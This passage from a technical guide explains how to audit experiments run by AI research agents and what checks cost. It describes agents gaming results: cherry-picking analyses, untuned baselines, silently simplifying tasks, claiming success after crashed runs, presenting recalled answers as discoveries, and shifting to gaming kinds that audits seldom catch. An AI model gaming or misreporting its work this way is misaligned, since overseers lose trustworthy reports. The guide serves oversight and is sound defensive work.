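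Training on audit results can also push the agent toward kinds of gaming that audits rarely detect. Suppose the organisation audits 10% of experiments and the penalty for detected gaming is 20 times the gain from it. If audits detect one kind of gaming 70% of the time, its expected penalty is 1.4 times the gain, so training discourages it. If they detect another kind 10% of the time, its expected penalty is 0.2 times the gain, so training encourages it. Detected cases would fall as the agent switched to the second kind. To notice this, the organisation can keep some random audits out of training and use a different method for them. For example, if the usual audit is a rerun, these could be replications on fresh tasks.

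## What still gets through after full reproduction

A result can pass every check and still be wrong, or be right but prove less than the paper suggests. The table compares the checks with seven kinds of gaming, assuming a complete log and careful checkers.

| Gaming | Log and tracing | Reading code | Rerun | Reimplementation | Fresh data | Human hour | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment never ran | catches | partly | catches | partly | partly | catches | no run produces the number |
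| Number from the wrong run | catches | misses | catches | partly | misses | partly | the number is real but belongs elsewhere |
| Code differs from paper | misses | partly | misses | partly | misses | partly | readers overlook steps that the paper omits |
| Test answers in training data | misses | partly | misses | misses | catches | partly | repeats train on the same answers |
| Best of many runs | catches | partly | partly | partly | catches | partly | new seeds still use the old test items |
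| Flattering test, metric or baseline | misses | partly | misses | misses | partly | partly | repeats copy the unfair comparison |
| Unsupported conclusion | misses | misses | misses | misses | partly | partly | all the numbers are right |

No check fully catches the problems in the last two rows. Four other problems get through because the checks depend on the assumptions that logging began early enough, that the paper describes the assigned task, that the agent worked out its results for itself, and that the scoring program is correct.

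### Selection before the log begins

Suppose someone tries 40 variants on a laptop before logging starts and gives the best one to the agent as a starting idea. The official log then accurately records one run but not the 40 earlier trials, the code matches the paper, and a rerun gives the reported 82.7%.

Selection like this leaves no record, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers kept every attempt and tested what reviewers could tell from the final result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave coding agents a dataset, a question and a short statement of belief, such as a view for or against immigration. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reached different conclusions from the same data. The gap was close to zero in the first round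 and grew as the agents tried more models. An AI reviewer that saw a summary of each final analysis found no major error in 137 of 160 (86%). In a smaller sample of 40 analyses, there were 31 (78%) in which most of the human reviewers found no major error.

Miao and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need the original log. Other agents analyse the same data in many defensible ways, and the auditor checks how unusual the reported result is among theirs. The m-value is

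m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it).

If 3 of 200 defensible comparisons of the two classifiers show a gain of 2.7 points or more, the m-value is 2 × 3/200, or 3%. For a question about immigration and support for the welfare state, a reference set of 4,392 analyses cost about $100. Of the results human teams had reported on this question, 13.5% had an m-value below 5%. About 5% would have if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the set. A small m-value is a warning, but it can't refute a result by itself, because the unusual analysis may be the only one that handles the data properly.

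If the agent itself did the selecting, an auditor can sometimes correct for it. *Inference after coding agents* tested four leading agents on simulated data with no real effects. When told to produce a compelling finding, they reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, when 5% would be normal. The correction resets the agent and runs it again on subsamples of the data, to see whether it picks the same analysis more often when that analysis looks good. If there is no effect, an analysis fixed in advance gives a p-value of p or lower with probability p. By Bayes' rule, the probability for an analysis that the agent chose is λ × p, where

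λ = (chance of choosing the analysis when its p-value is that low) / (overall chance of choosing it).

A p-value of 0.03 with a λ of 2 therefore becomes 0.06. In one application, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its own search. The method assumes a fixed prompt, so it can't correct for a person who rewrites the instructions after seeing the results. It also can't replay the 40 runs on the laptop.

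### Registering the plan first

Selection does much less harm if the plan is final before the data arrive. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) had eleven language models each analyse 240 experiments with no treatment effect. The models could revise their analysis over ten rounds. When they searched the complete data, they reported a false effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments. When they had to fix each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate was 5.4% to 7.9%. The researchers then ran this second set of analyses on the complete data and picked the most significant one each time, which raised the rate to between 8.8% and 12.1%. The lower rate therefore came from fixing each analysis before seeing the data it was tested on, since the analyses themselves were no better.

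A registered plan needs proof of its date. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the hash of a plan frozen at 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026, and the analysis stops if a registered file has changed. But the paper states that the only record of the time is in the team's private repository, so a reader can confirm that a copy of the plan is genuine but not that the plan came before the results. Sending the hash to an outside service, as with the run log, would solve this.

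A correctly dated plan proves little if the researchers could easily have run the experiment before writing it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) discuss this problem in research that uses language models to label data, in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They propose registering the whole procedure, then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. In the period they studied, the average wait for such a model was two weeks. They tested the idea on two tasks with no true effect: detecting AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available, and judging which of two days' food logs had fewer calories. On the first task, 17 of the 23 settings that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next. On the second, 32 of 44 did not.

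The food-log result is weaker than it looks. The task had 100 items, and any score of 53% or more counted as a false effect. Chance alone gives such a score about 31% of the time, so if the models' errors were independent, about 69% of purely accidental effects would disappear on the next model. That is close to the 73% observed, so testing on new items might have exposed false effects as well as testing on a new model did.

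For the classifier, next month's messages are the equivalent of an unreleased model, because nobody can have tuned a variant to messages that don't exist yet. The plan should name the variant, the baseline, the metric, the number of messages and the smallest gain that counts. If a language model does the labelling, the plan also has to fix the model, prompt and sampling settings. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists these among the choices that researchers can vary until they get the result they want. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues did not require registration at the time, so an organisation may have to adopt the rule itself.

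### A benchmark, metric or baseline that flatters

Registration doesn't make a comparison fair, since an agent can register an untuned baseline. Jr. AI Scientist, a research agent, starts from a published method and edits the code until its version does better. Reviewers at the Agents4Science conference objected that it had compared its version only with the original method. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) agrees, and says that such systems still need people to choose other methods and reproduce them accurately.

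Agents have since become good at building baselines. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from journal papers that presented new deep learning methods. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote a simple alternative for each, with a 30-minute limit on running time, no GPU and no pretrained models, since these may have been trained on the test data. Its baselines matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 36 tasks.

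The study also measured how much of the published method's advantage over a trivial predictor each baseline recovered:

strength = (baseline score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score).

The median was 95.5%, but a value can be high even when the improvement is real. If always guessing the most common category gets 50% of the messages right, the classifier's 80% baseline already has a strength of 30/32.7, or 92%. The count of 12 is easier to interpret. However, the task documentation usually included the published score, so the agent had a target, although it never saw the test labels.

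An organisation can therefore ask a separate agent to build the baseline, giving it as much computing time as the 40 variants had and not telling it about the 82.7% figure. This deals with a neglected baseline using modest resources, but it doesn't show whether the benchmark represents the real problem or whether accuracy is the right metric. If missing an urgent message is far worse than misfiling a newsletter, a variant can gain 2.7 points of accuracy and still be less useful. Someone who knows the work should choose the benchmark and metric before the agent starts.

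### A task made easier in both the code and the paper

Suppose an agent was assigned to sort messages into ten categories, but training kept failing, so it merged the categories into three. If the paper describes a three-category classifier, it matches the code, and a reimplementation from the paper gives the same score. A reviewer can detect the change only by comparing the paper with the original assignment.

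In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for changes like this in 30 attempts by agents to reproduce well-known machine learning methods. They found problems in 17 attempts, although the code usually ran.

| Problem | Attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished experiment | 16 | a main dataset is missing from the results |
| Weakened setup | 6 | training from scratch on 50,000 samples instead of starting from the pretrained model |
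| Missing core method or comparison | 5 | the agent never ran the baselines |
| Scale too small for the claimed advantage | 4 | without large-scale pretraining, a newer design lost to older ones |
| Mislabelled output | 2 | "acc" in the results file instead of "accuracy" |

Many attempts had more than one problem. In the study's case list, five of the 17 had only missing or mislabelled results, so 12 of 30 had a fault in the method, setup or scale. The counts by type are rough because the auditing program sorts failures partly by searching for phrases such as "from scratch".

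Some of these faults would be easy to catch. One agent tried to reproduce a learning method on simulated robots, and all nine runs crashed. Its report still claimed success on this kind of task, based on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing problem. A reader could refute that claim just by checking it against the log.

A weakened claim can still get through, as in one agent's attempt to reproduce SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled images. The original claim was that SimCLR beats earlier methods. The agent queued the baselines but never ran them, and it concluded that performance was "above chance". An auditor who compared that conclusion with the code and outputs would find that they agree, because the agent had replaced the original claim with one that was easier to support.

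Yu and colleagues also report that an agent replaced a text generator that wouldn't compile with a lookup that matched strings exactly, so nothing was learned. In their detailed notes on the same experiment, the generator instead answered from memory when the search for documents failed, and the agent counted those answers as a test of the search-based method. It's unclear which account is right, but in either case the score didn't measure the method.

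Their remedy is a contract written before the agent starts. It lists the claims, datasets, essential components, baselines, metrics and computing budget, and the auditing program compares the finished work with it. The contract also limits repairs. For example, an agent that runs out of memory is allowed to process fewer images at a time but not to shrink them.

That study took its contract from the paper being reproduced. New research has no such paper, so the organisation has to write the contract from its own assignment. For the classifier, the contract would specify ten categories, all the training messages and a tuned baseline. An agent that can't meet these terms should ask for a change, and an expert can then decide whether the simpler experiment still answers the question.

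### Results recalled from training data

A language model may have read the solution during training and present it as the outcome of its experiments, as GPT-6 Astra did with part of SDPO. When the model remembers a method, every rerun and every test on new items will succeed, because the score is genuine and only the claim of discovery is false. New items will expose a model that remembers the test answers, because then the score itself is wrong.

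The Discovery Certification Protocol tests the claim of discovery directly. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, describe it as a series of gates:

1. Before the run, register the task, model, starting information, tools, budget, baseline and scoring rules.
2. Gate 1: score the result on sealed data, and check that it beats the baseline by a useful margin.
3. Gate 2: give fresh copies of the same agent the same starting information and budget, plus every web page that the original agent saw. Withhold the original run's history and all new measurements. If any copy reaches the original score, within a small tolerance, the claim fails. Any valid method counts.
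4. Gate 3 (optional): continue the work from a saved checkpoint, with some copies getting true experimental feedback and others getting uninformative messages. If the feedback mattered, the first group should do better.

Gate 2 works against recalled answers because copies of a model share its memory. If the original agent could have produced the answer without running experiments, some of the copies probably can too.

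In one trial, an agent raised its score on a packing problem from 0.914 to 0.935. A copy of the agent that received no experimental feedback reached 0.936. This refuted the claim that the experiments had been necessary, but the solution was still valid. Likewise, if a copy designed an equally good classifier without training any variants, the organisation would have a better classifier but no reason to credit the 40 experiments with the improvement.

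When no copy produces the answer, the protocol uses the formula for a series of clean audits to put an upper limit on the chance that another copy would. For 96 copies and 99% confidence, the limit is 4.7%. Rare recall can still go undetected. If each copy has a 1% chance of producing the answer, all 96 fail with probability 0.99^96, or 38%.

Two tasks based on real data, one about yachts and one about radar signals, passed Gate 2, where the copies had no successes in 96 attempts. In each task, the agent had to work out how four on-off choices affect a prediction program. It started with the scores of two of the 16 combinations, measured eight more and predicted the other six. The copies could not measure any combinations, so their failure is unsurprising. Even when new copies could take measurements, only 9 of 30 reached the original score on the yacht task and 16 of 30 on the radar task,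 which suggests that luck contributed to the original scores. Both tasks had inconclusive results at Gate 3.

Ning and colleagues ran all of these trials themselves and issued no formal certificates. Two complete audits in simulated settings cost $54 and $61 in model fees, though longer projects would cost more. If the question allows it, using a newly invented task is a simpler way to guard against recall.

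### A scoring program with a flaw

If a scoring program makes a mistake, every repeat that uses the program will contain the same mistake. The Discovery Certification Protocol has this weakness because it uses one program to score the original result, the baseline and all the copies. For example, when a benchmark rewarded agents for scrambling table columns, a rerun would have confirmed the undeserved score.

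When the scorer is a language model, it can judge results poorly. Ding and colleagues describe ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded the agent's work.

The best way to catch scorer errors is to test the scorer on outputs whose correct score is already known. For the classifier, a perfect set of labels should get 100%, and a file with exactly 800 correct labels should get 80%. The files also need awkward cases, such as uncertain predictions, because a scorer that skips messages the classifier is unsure about could otherwise pass both tests. Someone who hasn't seen the original scorer can also write a second one from the definition of the metric, and the auditor can then investigate any differences. These checks find programming errors, but they can't show that the metric measures what the organisation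 cares about.

### Conclusions stronger than the data

A conclusion can change while the numbers stay almost the same. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* told two agents to choose, from the defensible analyses, the result closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code's share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a change within the margin of error, but its verdicts shifted towards the hypothesis. One run loosened its significance threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10. Anyone who reran the code would confirm the estimates and could easily miss that the standard for the verdict had changed.

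A registered decision rule prevents this. For example, the plan can state that the agent may report an improvement only if the 95% interval for the gain excludes zero. It can also specify what the agent may conclude if the interval includes zero, since failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none.

This kind of rule doesn't stop an agent from claiming too much about other data or about causes. For such claims, Fa and Culjak propose requiring agents to include their best attempt to refute their own result. Extra analyses used to take a lot of work, but an agent that can produce a claim with little effort can also test it with little effort. If the paper claims a better method for all text, the agent could test the method on another organisation's inbox, product reviews and messages in another language. It should write down beforehand which results would count against the claim.

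Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, a system that automates part of this. It works out what else should be true if a hypothesis is right, tests these consequences one after another, and converts each p-value into an e-value. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests, so e-values of 4 and 6 give 24. If there is no effect, the running product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The system can therefore keep adding tests without increasing its rate of false positives, as long as each e-value is valid given the earlier results.

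POPPER's method controls statistical error, but it doesn't ensure that the tests are relevant. In one of its false positives, an agent could mistake a genetic association in one type of blood cell for evidence of regulation that didn't exist. An agent can also choose tests that its claim will easily pass, so it's better if someone else chooses them.

### Which problems still need an expert

Collecting new data after registration largely removes the effect of earlier selection, and using invented tasks largely removes the effect of recall. Neither requires much expert judgment once the organisation has decided what to test. Running the scoring on known cases will reveal many scoring errors, and a separate agent can supply a well-tuned baseline.

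Experts still have to decide whether a benchmark represents the problem, which simplifications change the question, and which tests could disprove a claim. An organisation without an expert can protect itself by claiming only what it tested, for example that the variant beat a tuned baseline by a stated margin on the following month's messages from one inbox.

### Laboratory experiments

In laboratory research, rerunning the code repeats the analysis but not the measurement. If a robot contaminated a sample or an instrument was badly calibrated, the rerun uses the same faulty reading and returns the same result. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned how it had identified them, as Ding and colleagues note. Rerunning the identification program on the stored measurements would not have settled the dispute.

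Observational research has a similar limit, since more analysis of the vitamin D survey could not replace new measurements. POPPER has the same limit because its "experiments" are analyses of existing databases.

An auditor of laboratory work therefore needs physical evidence as well as files. The laboratory can keep part of each important sample and send it to another laboratory for measurement. It should include a known material and not reveal the expected result. This can expose a faulty instrument or a wrong identification, but it can't show that the procedure works, because the sample may be the one success in 40 attempts. Someone has to make the material again from the written instructions to test that.

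## Fitting the checks to a budget

Few organisations can afford every check on every result. In the classifier example, each experiment takes 40 runs of 15 minutes and costs $20 at $2 per GPU-hour, so the month's 200 experiments cost $4,000. Running every check on all 200 would cost more than twenty times as much, mostly for people's time.

### What one reproduction costs

The most detailed cost figures come from RECLAIM, in which four agents tried to reproduce 100 machine learning papers. Salunkhe and colleagues put the total cost at $4,835 for the 396 attempts that started, an average of $12.21 each. Only 73 attempts succeeded, so the total works out to $66 per confirmed reproduction. GPU time made up 78% of the total cost.

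The agent with the cheapest attempts didn't produce the cheapest reproductions:

| Agent | Cost per attempt | Confirmed reproductions | Cost per confirmed reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | $6.17 | 10 | $61 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $10.45 | 13 | $80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $13.66 | 27 | $50 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | $18.56 | 23 | $80 |

These prices are low partly because of how the benchmark works. It uses cheap models and counts an hour on an H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU, as $2. For each paper, the target is the smallest experiment that still supports the main claim, and no target needs more than 96 GPU-hours. Agents also gave up early, and if they had used their whole allowance, GPU time alone would have cost $51 per attempt. The total excludes the auditing model's fees and the work of the people who checked the targets.

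A review of the 168 papers that ICML 2026 selected for oral presentation gives far higher cost estimates. SAI, an organisation co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, downloaded the papers' code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with each claim. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that SAI completed 105 full reproductions, of which 34 recovered more than 40% of the paper's claims and 8 recovered more than 80%. SAI estimates that a complete rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper, over $100,000 for 17 papers and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive.

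Even the "full" reproductions left some experiments out. For the median paper, SAI recovered 28% to 30% of the claims, or 42% to 50% after excluding experiments that it hadn't run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Some of the low success rate is therefore due to the resources the experiments required and isn't evidence about whether the claims are true.

SAI's median of $8,900 is about 730 times the cost of an average RECLAIM attempt, mainly because SAI priced all of a paper's experiments, while RECLAIM chose one small experiment and excluded the largest. RECLAIM's figure also measures what agents used, including in attempts they abandoned, whereas SAI's estimates what finishing the work would cost. Hourly prices explain only a small part of the difference. SAI used Google Cloud's public on-demand prices, and even at $10 per GPU-hour, five times RECLAIM's rate, $8,900 would buy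 890 hours, compared with the 4.8 hours used by the average RECLAIM attempt.

The median is also a poor guide to a total budget. The 17 most expensive papers alone would cost at least $3.8 million, so the average over all 105 is at least $36,000, four times the median.

Very small budgets leave many questions unanswered. In the public event to reproduce ICML papers, Hugging Face offered $20 in GPU credit to each of the first 750 participants who requested it, which pays for ten hours at RECLAIM's rate. Abid reports that missing files and small-scale tests left many cases inconclusive.

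### A monthly plan for 200 experiments

The plan below applies the cheap checks to every experiment and the expensive ones to a few. It assumes that all 200 experiments are like the classifier example and use the same kind of messages.

| Stage | Experiments | GPU time and model fees | Human hours | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record every run and trace the headline number | 200 | $100 | 3 | look into 20 mismatches |
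| Score the headline claim on withheld data | 200 | $10 | 33 | label 4,000 new messages |
| Read the code and logs | 200 | $200 | 5 | look into 65 flags |
| Rerun with ten new seeds | 20 | $260 | 5 | prepare files, interpret differences |
| Reimplement twice | 5 | $400 | 10 | write briefs, find the causes of differences |
| Examine by hand | 5 | $100 | 5 | carry out the one-hour check |
| Total | | $1,070 | 61 | |

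If an hour of human time costs $100, the plan costs about $7,200 a month, or $36 per experiment. Applying all six stages to all 200 experiments would take about 690 hours of human time and cost $92,000.

Several of these prices are rough guesses. The table allows $1 per experiment for reading code, enough to read 400,000 tokens and write 20,000 at the rates for RECLAIM's auditing model. The agents' journal paid less than four cents per review, but its referees read only the text. Each rerun takes five GPU-hours and about $3 in model fees. The $40 for each reimplementation allows for a stronger model than RECLAIM's and some repeated training. The price of the hand examination includes $20 per experiment for a properly tuned baseline.

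Automated reading will probably get cheaper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the lowest price for detecting half the errors in a paper fell about 90-fold in a year. But human time accounts for 85% of the plan's cost, so even free models would save little unless they also raised fewer false alarms.

Labelling takes more than half of the human hours. Labelling 1,000 new messages instead of 4,000 would take about eight hours, but both of the test's error rates would rise from below 1% to about 9%. The organisation needs new messages each month because agents may build on variants that passed the previous month's test.

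The first three stages should finish before anyone chooses the 20 experiments to rerun, so that failed tests and confirmed flags count towards the risk score. The organisation can then draw 12 experiments from the high-risk group and 8 from the rest, as in the earlier sampling plan. The five examined by hand should include the results that people intend to use.

### How much gaming each stage removes

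Suppose the month's ten gamed experiments are of the following kinds.

| Kind of gaming | Experiments | Main check | Expected to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number from the wrong run, or from no run | 2 | tracing | 0.3 |
| Best of many runs | 3 | withheld data | almost none |
| Test answers in the training data | 1 | withheld data | almost none |
| Code differs from the paper | 2 | reading code | 1.1 |
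| Untuned baseline | 1 | hand examination | almost 1 |
| Unsupported conclusion | 1 | hand examination | almost 1 |

The first three stages would remove nearly seven of the ten. The estimate for tracing assumes it works as well as the recipe check, which caught 14 of 16 errors. The estimate for reading code uses the best model's 47% detection rate in SciCoQA. The mix of types of gaming is invented, and the plan would do worse if more agents neglected their baselines.

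The last three stages cost about $2,800 and would remove only about 0.1 gamed experiments a month, because they cover so few experiments. They are still worth having because they show what the cheaper checks miss, can reveal new kinds of gaming and protect the results that matter most. If reruns or hand examinations repeatedly turn up the same fault, the organisation should look for an inexpensive way to check all 200 experiments for it.

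If all the experiments compare their variants with the same baseline, the organisation can tune that baseline once, with 40 runs costing $20, and require every agent to use it, so that no experiment relies on an untuned one.

### When one result would justify a costly decision

An extra check is worth its price if

price < q × d × L,

where q is the chance that the result is wrong after the earlier checks, d is the share of wrong results that the extra check would catch, and L is the loss from acting on a wrong result. About 3 gamed experiments in 200 remain after the first three stages, so q is about 1.5%. If an hour's examination with a tuned baseline costs $120 and catches a third of them, it pays for itself when L is more than $24,000. False alarms raise this threshold somewhat, and honest mistakes, which the 1.5% leaves out, lower it.

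Suppose the organisation would lose $200,000 by replacing its working classifier with one that is no better. The hour is then worth about $1,000, and the organisation should add more checks:

1. Rerun the variant and a tuned baseline with ten new seeds ($33).
2. Have models from three companies reimplement the method ($120 and four hours of human time).
3. Ask two experts to spend a day each on the question, the comparison and the conclusion (16 hours).
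4. Register a decision rule, then score both classifiers on 4,000 messages that arrive afterwards (33 hours).

This costs about $5,500, less than 3% of the possible loss. If the new classifier passes, the organisation can still limit the damage from a mistake by using it on a small share of messages first.

The new messages in the last step are essential if the organisation picked this result because it was the month's best. On the 4,000 messages in the monthly plan, the standard error of a gain is about 0.5 points. If the scores of 200 useless variants varied independently, the best would show a gain of about 2.75 standard errors, or 1.4 points. The monthly test can screen 200 experiments, but the winner's score on it is inflated in the same way as the original 82.7%.

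### Making the checks cheap in advance

Several decisions made before an experiment starts can greatly reduce the cost of checking it.

The agent can run a small version of the experiment alongside the full one and report both results. For example, it could train the variant and the baseline on a tenth of the messages with three seeds each. An auditor can then repeat the small version for a fraction of the cost of the full one. This doesn't confirm the full-size result, but a failure to reproduce the small one would be an early warning. The organisation should define the small version before the agent starts, or the agent may choose whichever small test gives the best result.

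Saved intermediate outputs let an auditor repeat one step at a time. If the agent saves the cleaned messages, the trained classifier and the predicted labels, the auditor can check the scoring in seconds, the predictions in minutes and the training in a quarter of an hour. The agent could have invented any of these files, so the auditor should choose at random which steps to repeat, and only after the agent has submitted all the hashes.

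Fixed seeds make the first rerun much cheaper, because a single 50-cent run should almost match the original score. Important results still need reruns with new seeds.

The agent should also supply one command that regenerates the headline number from a clean start. RECLAIM requires such a command in every agent's final report. In that study, 58 of the 73 successful attempts ran the original researchers' main program, compared with 160 of the 299 failed ones. Some of the difference may come from papers that released no code, but a working command at least saves the auditor from guessing how the parts of the code fit together.

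Recording the GPU-hours for each result helps the auditor plan. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues could take the target experiment's computing needs directly from only 20 of the 100 papers. They also charged agents for GPUs that sat idle while the model generated its reasoning, so releasing the GPU between runs can save money.

A faster program can bring a slow calculation within budget. Schwartz and colleagues report that their workflow made a calculation more than ten times faster in 496 of 4,452 economics articles, with similar or better accuracy. Since the faster program is new code, an auditor should first confirm that its output agrees with the original's on a small input.

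### When nobody can repeat the training

Some training runs are too expensive to repeat, and some experiments can't be repeated exactly on any budget because the models they used are no longer available. According to Huxiu, four of the papers that SAI reviewed rely on models that their providers have withdrawn. If a model's outputs were saved, an auditor can use them to recheck only the analysis.

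For a large training run, an auditor can repeat short segments. During training, the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can continue. To support this check, each checkpoint has to include the model's weights, the internal state of the training algorithm, the state of the random number generator and the position in the training data. The check then has five steps:

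1. During training, send the hash of each checkpoint to an outside log as soon as the program saves it.
2. After training, choose some segments at random.
3. Load the checkpoint at the start of each segment and train to the next one, using the recorded code and data.
4. Compare the new checkpoint with the saved one, using both the weights and the predictions on a fixed set of examples.
5. Repeat one segment twice to measure how much honest reruns differ, and set the tolerance from that before judging the others.

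Suppose a run cost $2 million and saved checkpoints that divide it into 100 equal segments. Repeating one segment costs about $20,000. The chance that the auditor picks at least one false segment depends on how many there are:

| Segments repeated | Cost | 1 of 100 false | 10 of 100 false | 50 of 100 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $60,000 | 3% | 27% | 88% |
| 10 | $200,000 | 10% | 67% | 99.9% |

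Checking a few random segments of a training run can expose a largely invented run but will probably miss a brief intervention, such as a short period of training on test answers. To look for these, the auditor can also check segments where the model suddenly improves. The first segment always needs checking, because an agent could start from a model that had already learned the test answers and claim that it started from random weights.

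The auditor also has to compare the run log with the computing bill, because repeating segments can't reveal whether the agent made several large runs and reported the best. To test whether the method is better than the baseline, which repeating segments can't show either, the auditor can train both at several smaller sizes, such as 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of the original computing time. If the gain shrinks steadily as the size increases, the claim about the full-size model is doubtful. If the gain holds, the claim is more plausible, though some effects appear or disappear only at full size.

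Other checks need no training. Scoring a finished model on withheld data usually costs far less than training it, so even a $2 million model can get the same fresh test as the small classifier. An auditor can also compare the saved model with its description. Huxiu describes a paper whose main selling point was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters. SAI found that 6.31% of the parameters in the released checkpoint had been trained, about eight times the stated share.

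If a result passes these partial checks, the auditor should still leave it as "undetermined" rather than "reproduced", because nobody has repeated the experiment at its original size. The auditor should also list what passed, for example ten of 100 training segments, the score on withheld data and the comparison with the baseline at 1% of full size.
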